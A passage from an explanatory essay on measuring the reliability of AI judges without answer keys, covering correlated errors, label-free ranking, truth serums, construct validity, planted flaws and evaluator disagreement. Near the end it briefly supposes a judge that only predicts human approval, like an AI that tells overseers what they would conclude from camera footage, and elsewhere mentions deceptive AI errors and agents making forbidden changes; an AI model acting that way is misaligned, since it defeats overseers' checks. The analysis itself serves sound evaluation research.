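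The method can also serve as a definition, on which the correct label is the value of the hidden variable that best explains these judges' agreement. This definition is substantive because it specifies the judges and a calculation, it rules out some labels, and anyone can apply it without first knowing which replies are helpful. But when the judges respond to length, it describes length rather than helpfulness. The same problem arises with other properties. If people judge the weight of stones by their size, for example, the hidden variable will be size, and a large piece of pumice will get the label "heavy".

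The labels would be good evidence of helpfulness if the judges shared nothing except their sensitivity to it, but we cannot tell from the ratings whether this condition holds. One could instead define helpfulness as whatever variable makes the judges' errors independent. On this constitutive reading, the long replies in the example really would be the helpful ones.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from other influences that judges share. The method allows for several hidden factors and usually treats the one that explains the most shared variation as quality. In a dataset of peer reviews of research papers, one of the other factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. A version of CARE was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets. On one dataset of choices between two answers, it was 78% accurate, compared with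 70% for majority vote and 55% for Dawid–Skene.

This is an improvement, but the rule for identifying quality fails if the factor the judges share most is length. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right factor. The choice of factor then depends on the human ratings as well as the judges' agreement.

### How correlated the errors of language models are

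Recent measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Some questions may have one especially plausible wrong option, but the errors are correlated whatever the cause. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies made them.

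Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, into a number of effective votes:

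> Effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with this correlation could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Across the datasets Kohli tested, Dawid–Skene and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges. Some of the "errors" may be acceptable readings of ambiguous sentences, since a third of the items were chosen from those on which people disagreed most.

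A much larger panel did little better in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The average correlation can also understate the risk that every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 3.3% of questions in one mix of benchmarks, while a standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 0.11%. Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, where events supply the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

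Choosing judges from different model families helps less than one might hope. If two judges wrongly accept a proportion *p* and *q* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

> Share of false claims that both accept = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested one kind of probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They found correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With *p* and *q* both at 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this share only from 9.8% to 8.2%.

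Models that work in different ways can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that only assigns probabilities to the permitted answers. In 84 cases selected because Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label, the ordinary judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. In all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

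Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the criteria given to the AI judges. If so, the judges may have applied the written criteria correctly, while the human labels recorded something slightly different. The judges could agree with one another whether or not this explanation is correct.

### Ranking models without labels

Some newer methods rank AI models without labelling each reply. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), AI judges compare two models' replies at a time. Each model *i* has a quality score *s*ᵢ, and each judge *k* has a discrimination γₖ, which says how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality:

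> P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

The method estimates all of these numbers together. In one panel, the most discriminating judge had a γ of 3.51 and the least discriminating had a γ of 0.046. If one model scores 0.5 more than another, the first judge prefers the higher-scoring model about 85% of the time and the second judge about 51% of the time. The method therefore gives the second judge's votes very little weight.

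Weighting judges this way seems to work better than treating them alike. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' replies, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. In simulations, more data narrowed the unweighted method's margins of error without making its wrong scores more accurate.

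The assumptions resemble those of Dawid and Skene. Reversing the sign of every *s* and every γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is the same ambiguity as between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1. Xu and colleagues remove it by requiring every γ to be positive. They also assume that judges' errors are independent given the scores, and leave shared biases to future work. If every judge rewards length, *s* ranks the models by length and γ measures how sensitive each judge is to length. The researchers caution that γ measures discrimination relative to the learned ranking, not "objective correctness". Agreement with human votes is some evidence that the ranking reflects quality, though voters may also like long replies.

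*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge's scores can reveal the true ranking of models when the scale has only two levels, such as correct and incorrect, as long as the judge treats all the models' answers alike and does not tend to swap the two labels. With three or more levels, similar assumptions no longer guarantee the right ranking, even with unlimited data.

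For example, suppose a judge gives model A a score of 1 on 40% of its answers and 3 on the rest, and gives model B a score of 2 every time. If the judge is accurate, A averages 2.2 and B 2.0. But the judge might be overrating conventional answers and underrating unusual ones. If all of A's 3s went to conventional answers that deserve 2, and all of B's answers were unusual ones that deserve 3, the true averages would be 1.6 for A and 3.0 for B. The scores alone don't rule out such a judge, though researchers may think it unlikely.

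### What disagreement rules out

Researchers can set upper limits on judges' accuracy without assuming independence. If two judges give different labels to an item that has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a proportion *d* of all items, their accuracies therefore add up to at most 2 − *d*, and they cannot both be above 1 − *d*/2. In the three-judge example, B and C disagree on 38% of items, so their accuracies cannot both be above 81%.

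*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning into an alarm that goes off when no answer key would let every judge meet a chosen standard. The same reasoning applies to human experts. Experts who compared chatbot replies for a well-known benchmark agreed about 80% of the time, and two experts who agree that often cannot both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel thinks that researchers who derive an answer key from disagreeing experts should report limits like this.

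Complete agreement does not rule out any level of accuracy, since two judges who always agree may both be right or both be wrong about every item. The limits on accuracy also assume that each item has one correct label. If both labels are acceptable for an item, two judges can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some mistakes even when judges agree. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", exactly one of which is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing which claim is false. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and researchers could tell from the contradictions alone that at least 11% were. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the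 true one, their answers contain no contradiction, so the method misses the error.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that the judges' answers establish little without further assumptions. Suppose developers want to know what proportion of comments is toxic, and an AI judge flags 30%. The true proportion could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the judge's answers might be unrelated to toxicity. Adding more judges does not help if there are no limits on how their errors can depend on one another.

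Outside information narrows the range. If developers know that the judge flags at least 80% of toxic comments and at most 10% of the others, then between about 22% and 37.5% of comments must be toxic. But to know this, they need evidence that doesn't come from the judges, such as a set of comments with trustworthy labels.

### Testing a judge with challenges

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes testing a single AI judge without an answer key. The judge labels an item and then produces a similar item that it says deserves the same label. A verifier, which may be another AI model, chooses one of two checks at random. It asks either whether parts of the two items match on each criterion in the rubric, or whether the rubric gives the same results for both items as a whole. The judge has to commit to its similar item before it knows which check it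 will face.

de Wynter argues that a judge that does not know the labels can prepare for one check but not both, and proves that it has at most a (1/4)^*r* chance of escaping detection after *r* rounds. For three rounds this is 1 in 64. The proof assumes that an item's correct label follows from the rubric's criteria and a rule for combining them. The verifier never sees that rule, so a judge that passes has mainly demonstrated that it can apply the criteria.

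In the most realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. It passed about 87% of the time with the rubric for the task and about 1% of the time with a different rubric, for which it could not give the correct labels. Against labels from native speakers, its accuracy with the first rubric was 76%. The test therefore distinguished a task the judge could do fairly well from one it could not, but the pass rate did not equal the judge's accuracy. GPT-4.1 was also the verifier. The experiment used some labelled data, because de Wynter chose the prompts using human labels.

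As de Wynter acknowledges, the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". One of the West Frisian criteria was that the reply must be correct. This criterion is trivial unless something else determines what counts as correct. A judge and a verifier with the same mistaken idea of correctness could approve each other's work.

### Rewarding honest reports

Human judges may also be careless or say what they think others want to hear. Rewarding them for correct answers would help, but that requires an answer key. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed an alternative called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

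> Score for an answer = ln(share of people who gave it / typical predicted share)

The typical predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and people earn a separate score for predicting accurately. Suppose that 100 people say whether the first Aunt Dahlia critique succeeds. The 40 who say no have noticed that premise 1 only reports a belief, and they predict that 35% will say no. The other 60 predict 20%. The typical prediction for "no" is about 25%, so "no" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The typical prediction for "yes" is about 74%, so "yes" scores ln(0.60/0.74), or about −0.2.

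People who hold an opinion usually treat it as some evidence that others hold it too. They should therefore expect their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts, so an honest answer has the best expected score. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group of rational people who start with the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. It does not show that honesty is the only equilibrium, and it concerns whether answers are sincere, not whether they are true. If all the judges sincerely mistake length for quality, each still gets the best expected score by reporting that the longer answer is better.

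In 2017, Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed taking the "surprisingly popular" answer as the correct one. In the Aunt Dahlia example this is "no", although most people said yes. The idea is that people who know the right answer can often predict that others will miss it, while those who are wrong don't realise how many people know better. Under idealised assumptions about how people form their opinions, the method finds the correct answer. But believers in a conspiracy theory also know that most people reject it, and if the majority underestimates how many believers there are, the method will select the theory as correct.

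Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards people for predicting the answers of another group of skilled judges. It is meant for questions whose answers won't be known soon enough to use for scoring, such as questions about the distant future. If people expect the other group to work carefully and come close to the truth, they have good reason to look for the truth themselves. The scores don't guarantee that they will, because if each group expects the other to favor longer responses, both will score best by favoring them too.

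Reciprocal scoring can also discourage the most perceptive raters from saying what they think. Suppose a rater notices a flaw in a critique and thinks its strength is 0.2, but expects the other group to miss the flaw and give it 0.5. The rater does best to report 0.5. The Bayesian truth serum could reward the same rater for giving an unpopular answer, provided enough other people had noticed the flaw too. A rater who alone noticed it might lose points for an honest answer under either method.

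## Testing whether the labels measure the property they name

Judges can agree closely and report honestly while responding to the wrong property. To find out whether ratings of helpfulness measure helpfulness, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the ratings. They could avoid needing this evidence by defining helpfulness as whatever the rating procedure measures.

### Making the procedure the definition

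The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed definitions of this kind in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had noticed that physicists described distant events as simultaneous without saying how anyone could tell, and Bridgman wanted to prevent similar surprises. He held that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people apply it, a view philosophers call operationalism. Length, for example, is what people find by laying a ruler along an object. Astronomers can't lay a ruler out to a star, so they use light instead, and Bridgman concluded that they are strictly using a different concept, which should have a different name.

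An earlier version of this idea appeared in psychology. Edwin Boring (1923), in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, reports that people who repeat an intelligence test get much the same score, and that the differences between them are roughly the same on a second test. His remark that intelligence is what the tests test was a starting point for discussing such results, and he recognised that the word ordinarily means more.

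Developers could similarly define the strength of a critique as the number produced by a specific procedure with named raters, a fixed rubric and a rule for averaging. This definition is substantive, and anyone can apply it. It ends arguments about what strength really is, and two laboratories that follow the procedure can compare their results.

Defining a critique's strength as whatever the rating procedure measures causes a problem when somebody wants to change the rubric. Suppose developers notice that raters give high marks to critiques that merely sound confident, and they add a rule against doing so. They would normally call this an improvement. But under this definition, each rubric perfectly measures its own property, so the old one contained no mistake to correct, and scores from before and after the change measure different things. An operationalist could reply that several similar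 procedures can define a single property. Someone then has to decide which procedures are similar enough, and the natural reason for excluding one is that it measures something else.

If a property is defined as whatever a procedure measures, the procedure can't fail to measure it, however badly designed it is. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) imagined asking a committee of sports experts for a test of athletic ability. The test had to take no more than an hour, suit large numbers of men at once, and measure their capacity for their whole careers. Lippmann thought similar claims were made for many intelligence tests. If the committee's scores defined athletic ability, a man who failed the test would lack athletic ability even if he then won races for ten years.

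Users who see a high score for "helpfulness" expect replies that help them. Under the stipulation, developers are entitled to report only a high score on "procedure 12", from which users would expect much less.

### Construct validity

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term "construct" for an attribute that nobody had defined by a procedure and that could not be checked directly against an outside fact. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other attributes and with observations. A test of anxiety, for example, should give higher scores just before an exam than during a holiday, and the scores should have little to do with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects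 the property it is named after, and researchers build a case for it by testing many such predictions.

Researchers can also make predictions about ratings of a critique's strength. Deleting the main reason from a critique should lower its rating, but rewording the critique should not. Nor should the ratings simply follow length. In the earlier example of three judges who were detecting length, researchers could have discovered the problem by counting words, without asking anyone how helpful the replies were. If longer replies tend to be more helpful, researchers should expect some correlation, so they also need to decide how much is too much.

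Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. They rejected defining validity by correlation. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid in it expand. If helpful replies tend to be long, a judge who responds only to length will give ratings that correlate with helpfulness, even though helpfulness does not cause them. One way to check for this is to pad an unhelpful reply with useless sentences and see whether its rating rises.

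This account fits the evidential reading of labels. If a critique's strength is just the average rating it receives, its strength can't cause that rating. On the evidential reading, it is less obvious how strength causes anything, since strength isn't a physical quantity like heat, but the features that make a critique strong can have effects. For example, a rater may notice that a critique identifies a false premise and raise its score.

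In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should adopt this way of working. They distinguish four levels. To measure how much an AI system's output demeans social groups, for example, developers start with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "demeaning". They narrow it to an explicit definition, such as a count of certain patterns, including comparisons of a group to an animal or a disease. They then build instruments, such as guidelines for annotators, and use the instruments to obtain measurements.

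Separating these levels helps people locate a disagreement. For example, a person with a disability may object that the definition leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Training the annotators better would not answer this objection, because it is about the definition. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument, so nobody can tell whether the concept or the instrument is at fault.

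They list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The examples in the last column apply them to critiques.

| Validity | What researchers ask | Example for the strength of critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and instrument look reasonable? | A philosopher reads the rubric |
| Content | Do they cover the whole concept and nothing else? | The rubric may omit a way in which critiques fail |
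| Convergent | Do scores resemble those from validated measures of the same or a similar property? | Compare ratings under another rubric |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from measures of other properties? | Compare ratings with length |
| Hypothesis | Do scores confirm what people already know? | Critiques that misquote their target should score lower |
| Predictive | Do scores predict related facts? | See how far readers change their minds |
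| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Writers may learn to please the raters |

Wallach and colleagues argue that comparing an instrument's results with a labelled dataset, which some developers think is enough, tests only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels need validating too. Their own list of kinds of validity doesn't fully solve this problem. Comparing two rubrics helps only if someone has already validated one of them, and a philosopher who finds a rubric reasonable is giving another verdict. Consequential validity concerns whether people should use a score, not whether the score is right. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive answer about how much evidence is enough.

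### Flaws planted on purpose

A researcher who puts an error into a text knows it is there without asking anyone to find it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled correct and flawed solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and asked a model whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was.

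Some labels depend more on verdicts than others. Experts deliberately wrote errors into 191 of the science solutions. In the medical solutions, AI models made the errors on their own, and clinicians then identified them. The medical errors are more realistic, but the clinicians could have missed some or objected to something that was right. Recchia and colleagues accept that planted errors may differ from those a deceptive AI would make.

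Results change a lot when models must identify the flaw as well as give a verdict. On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. In the hardest test, each argument was right about whether a computer program worked but had a flaw in its reasoning. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and the human baseline was 26%. The first Aunt Dahlia critique likewise correctly concludes that the argument fails but gives a bad reason. The score still depends partly on a verdict, because a second AI model decided whether the error a model named was the one the expert had described, but this is usually easier than finding the error.

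*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the planting of flaws. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document. One conversation in each pair contains a flaw in a single turn, such as a made-up answer or a refusal to answer a question that the document settles. An AI judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw, and which of seven types the flaw belongs to. The judge gets credit only if all three answers are right.

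Each judge and each pair then receives a number, θ, which represents the judge's ability or the pair's difficulty:

> P(judge *j* is right about pair *q*) = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q)

A judge whose ability is three times a pair's difficulty should judge that pair correctly 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 21 judges and GPT-5.5 ranked second. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A model can therefore rank higher on a test it wrote, even when the location of the flaw is known.

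Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed automatic checks that the flaw was present, was in the right turn and was the only flaw. The researchers then removed 118 pairs on which every judge got the same result, because such pairs can't help to rank the judges. They inspected 120 of the remaining pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label. They also removed the hardest 5%, where bad labels were most common, and ended with 652 pairs.

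These removals are reasonable for ranking judges, and restoring the hardest pairs barely changed the order. But they let the judges' verdicts influence which labels are kept. Tang and colleagues think a pair that every judge gets wrong probably has a bad label. It might equally have a good label and expose an error that all the judges share, which comparing the judges with one another can't reveal.

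Planting a flaw also requires agreement about what counts as one. If a researcher changes a quotation or deletes the word "not" from a proof, nobody will dispute that the result is worse. But if the researcher rewrites the good Aunt Dahlia critique, which finds the moral content in premise 2, so that it blames premise 1, the change is a flaw only if premise 1 is not a moral claim. The experts and Opus 4 disagreed about whether it is.

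### Consistent answers

Some mistakes show up in a judge's answers without any label at all. ACCoRD, the benchmark of consistency that Cooper and colleagues include in their index, asks a model for probabilities or preferences on conceptual questions and checks whether they fit together. For example, the model gives the probability of A, and another instance of the same model gives the probability of A and B together. Two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, so:

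> P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

AI models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automatic process checked them. The team examined and approved 567 of these by hand, and only those count towards the index. The checking matters because a constraint's logic can be faulty. For example, if a question uses a word in two senses, a model can violate the constraint without making a mistake.

Let A be the claim that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument is a moral claim, and B the claim that the argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is". Here are the answers of three imaginary models.

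| Model | P(A) | P(A and B) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.75 | No |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes |

We can tell that Model X has made a mistake without deciding whether premise 1 is a moral claim. Y and Z both pass, although they disagree almost completely about A. If the experts are right about premise 1, Y is badly wrong despite being perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for getting everything right. Training a model to be consistent could make its errors harder to detect by bringing its other answers into line with a mistaken one.

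An inconsistent judge can still be useful. A model that gives a probability of 0.70 to A and 0.71 to "A and B" has broken the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but both answers may be nearly right. Cooper and colleagues conclude only that when a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people should not trust its reasoning about them by default.

### Facts hidden from the rater or learned later

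Researchers can also test raters on cases that a fact will settle, before the raters know that fact. The chess experts faced such a test when a computer showed that they had underrated the two bishops.

Medicine has this kind of test for only some diagnoses. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months in 2019 observing a large US hospital as it considered five AI tools for reading medical images. All five had impressive published results, mostly scored on a scale where 1 means that the tool perfectly separates patients with a condition from those without it. The hospital then tried each tool on its own patients, using labels from its own experts, and all five disappointed.

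| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, revised by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist's outlines |
| Bone age | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
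| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that expert labels hide much uncertainty and leave out the practices experts use to cope with it. In daily work, a radiologist compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones. In the mammogram tool's study, the readers saw only the current image, which kept the comparison with the AI even but made the task unlike real practice.

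The disappointing trials established that the tools and the hospital's experts often disagreed, but they did not establish that the tools were inaccurate. For the bone-age tool, both the developers' labels and the hospital's were opinions, and radiologists use different atlases of children's hands to form them. The tool might have matched its developers' radiologists and disagreed with the hospital's because the two groups disagreed with each other. For the breast tools, the hospital's test was mostly weaker than the developers', since it replaced many biopsies with one person's reading. Radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on a first mammogram in the US, so a tool that detected some of these would have lost points for it. One manager noticed "a lot of situations where the radiologist was wrong".

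Evidence gathered later can also be incomplete. Doctors take biopsies mainly from patients who already look suspicious, so a biopsy rarely reveals a cancer that nobody suspected. Follow-up can reveal one, but a manager pointed out that this takes at least a year, and the ultrasound trial's follow-up lasted three months. For bone age and the edges of brain tumours, further testing is unlikely to settle the answer. The hospital nonetheless went ahead with those two tools and the chest tool, but hesitated over the breast tools. Its method of measuring tumours was so poor that, one manager said, "almost anything would be an improvement".

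Ratings of arguments can sometimes be checked against later facts too. Raters could score the arguments for and against an unproved mathematical conjecture and wait for it to be proved or disproved. A single result would not reveal much, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But if, over hundreds of conjectures, highly rated arguments didn't have true conclusions more often than poorly rated ones, something would be wrong with the ratings.

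### Judges with and without a reference answer

Developers often give an AI judge a reference answer to compare with the reply it is marking. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much the judge's accuracy depends on the reference answer, using 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. In one finance question, a two-year telephone lease costs $21,000 in total, and the model has to work out the expense for the first nine months. The answer is $21,000 × 9/24, or $7,875.

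Before testing any judges, the researchers checked the existing benchmark's 40 reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Anyone who had treated the reference answers as ground truth would have penalised some correct replies.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 replies. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows how closely three of them agreed with the experts when choosing the correct reply from a pair, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

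| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without an expert's answer, the judges did well mainly on questions they could answer themselves. The judges were models from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions, but the same pattern may well appear on questions that are hard for them.

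The correctness of the reference mattered more than its author. In a test limited to questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, judges marking single replies agreed with the experts at 0.69 when given a human's reference, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's correct one, and 0.46 when given none. When the researchers supplied deliberately wrong references, agreement fell to 0.21. Judges occasionally noticed the error and overruled the reference, but usually it misled them.

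The human experts also saw the written answers, so if one of those answers had been wrong, the experts and the judge might have made the same mistake and agreed perfectly. This is a small worry for the telephone lease, where anyone can repeat the calculation, but a serious one for the critique about freedom and money, where a reference answer could only be another person's verdict. Giving a judge Oesterheld's 0.83 or Emery Cooper's 0.30 would probably move the judge closer to that person's score, but this wouldn't be evidence of a better judge.

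### One score for three properties

A judge can also be consistent but wrong because its score measures something other than the property it is named for. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* examined 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. An AI judge that read each conversation twice gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The judge's repeatability makes it highly reliable, but doesn't show what it was measuring.

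The evaluators used different information. The benchmark's scoring compares the final state of the company's database with an answer key. The AI judge reads the conversation, and a second version of it also reads the company's policy. A simple rule without AI checks only whether the task required a change to the database and whether one took place. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it and the conversation ended politely, so the judge passed the agent. The benchmark's scoring and the simple rule both failed it.

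The two annotators who labelled 120 of the conversations judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They did not give a single verdict on "success". The table gives each evaluator's estimated agreement with these labels across all the conversations. The last row is for a rule that always outputs yes.

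| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| AI judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| AI judge with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Simple rule | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Always yes | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The AI judge did barely better than passing every conversation. It passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When it also received the policy, it passed none of them, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

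The study also reports that the simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes. It was bound to, because a conversation counted among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the rule flags every such change. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the annotators found a wrong decision about the database. The rule caught 24 of them and missed the other 29, mostly because the agent was supposed to make a change and made the wrong one.

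No evaluator judged policy compliance better than a rule of always answering yes. The evaluators may be poor at judging it, but the labels are also weak. The two annotators at first agreed on only 65% of conversations. They then met and adopted a narrower criterion, which required only the final outcome to comply, and agreement rose to 74%. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, since both annotators now said yes more often. One annotator was the study's author, Sungbin Im, and the other worked at the same organisation. Labelling the three properties separately at least revealed which labels were weak, which a single label for success would have hidden.

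### Whether success on checkable items carries over

Planted flaws, later facts and answer keys work only on items that researchers know something about independently of the rater. Developers also want to use AI judges where nobody has such knowledge, so they have to assume that a judge that does well on checkable items will do well on uncheckable ones.

Some evidence favours this assumption. Tang and colleagues' ranking of judges stayed broadly the same across machine learning, biomedicine and finance, and it should have varied much more if judging were a different skill in every subject. When they changed the model that wrote the conversations, the order of the 19 judges that hadn't written any also hardly changed. Some errors also look much the same in every subject. A judge who notices that a financial report contradicts itself can probably notice when a philosophical essay does. Misreadings,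 which can happen in any subject, caused many of the early disagreements among LMCA's raters.

Other evidence counts against it. Cooper and colleagues observe that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically, because training depends heavily on reliable feedback. If so, scores on checkable items would overestimate performance on uncheckable ones. Even performance in one checkable subject does not always predict performance in another. Recchia and colleagues found that the ranking of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at identifying errors reversed between programming and science. In the first version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether models that learn to check reasoning step by step in mathematics will also find errors in medicine, law or biology. Mathematics is checkable because its reasoning usually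 follows clear steps and its errors are relatively unambiguous, features that uncheckable subjects often lack.

A small change of format can also alter a ranking. When Tang and colleagues asked judges to rate conversations from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, the new ranking correlated at 0.81 with the old one. That is high, but the material was the same, and moving from finance to ethics is a much larger change.

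No Free Labels suggests that judges mark replies well mainly when they can answer the question themselves. If so, their success on checkable questions may come from knowing the answers, in which case it gives little reason to trust them on a question about freedom that neither they nor anyone else can settle.

A judge may also have learned to predict what people will approve of. Like the AI that reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage of the diamond, it would give the right answers wherever people can check properly, so most checkable items can't distinguish it from a judge that is actually assessing the argument. An item can distinguish them when a hidden fact contradicts what people would say, as when radiologists consider a scan harmless but a biopsy shows cancer. Researchers should give such items special weight, because a judge that gets them right is doing more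 than imitating the raters, at least on those items.

Researchers can partly test the assumption. They can train a judge on mathematics and programming, test it on medical cases with known outcomes, and see how much its accuracy falls. They can also rank checkable items by how hard they are to check. If accuracy falls steadily as checking gets harder, they should expect it to be lower still on items that can't be checked. If accuracy stays level, they have some reason for confidence, though they still have to assume that it stays level on those items too.

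How reasonable that step is depends on the kind of error. It seems fairly safe for misquotations, contradictions and invalid inferences, because uncheckable arguments contain the same errors and people can recognise them once somebody points them out. It is much less safe for how much weight an intuition deserves, which the four raters of the freedom critique still disagreed about. Nobody can insert a weight known to be wrong, or wait for events to reveal the right one, so a judge's record at finding errors in computer programs gives little reason to trust its choice between 0.30 and 0.83.
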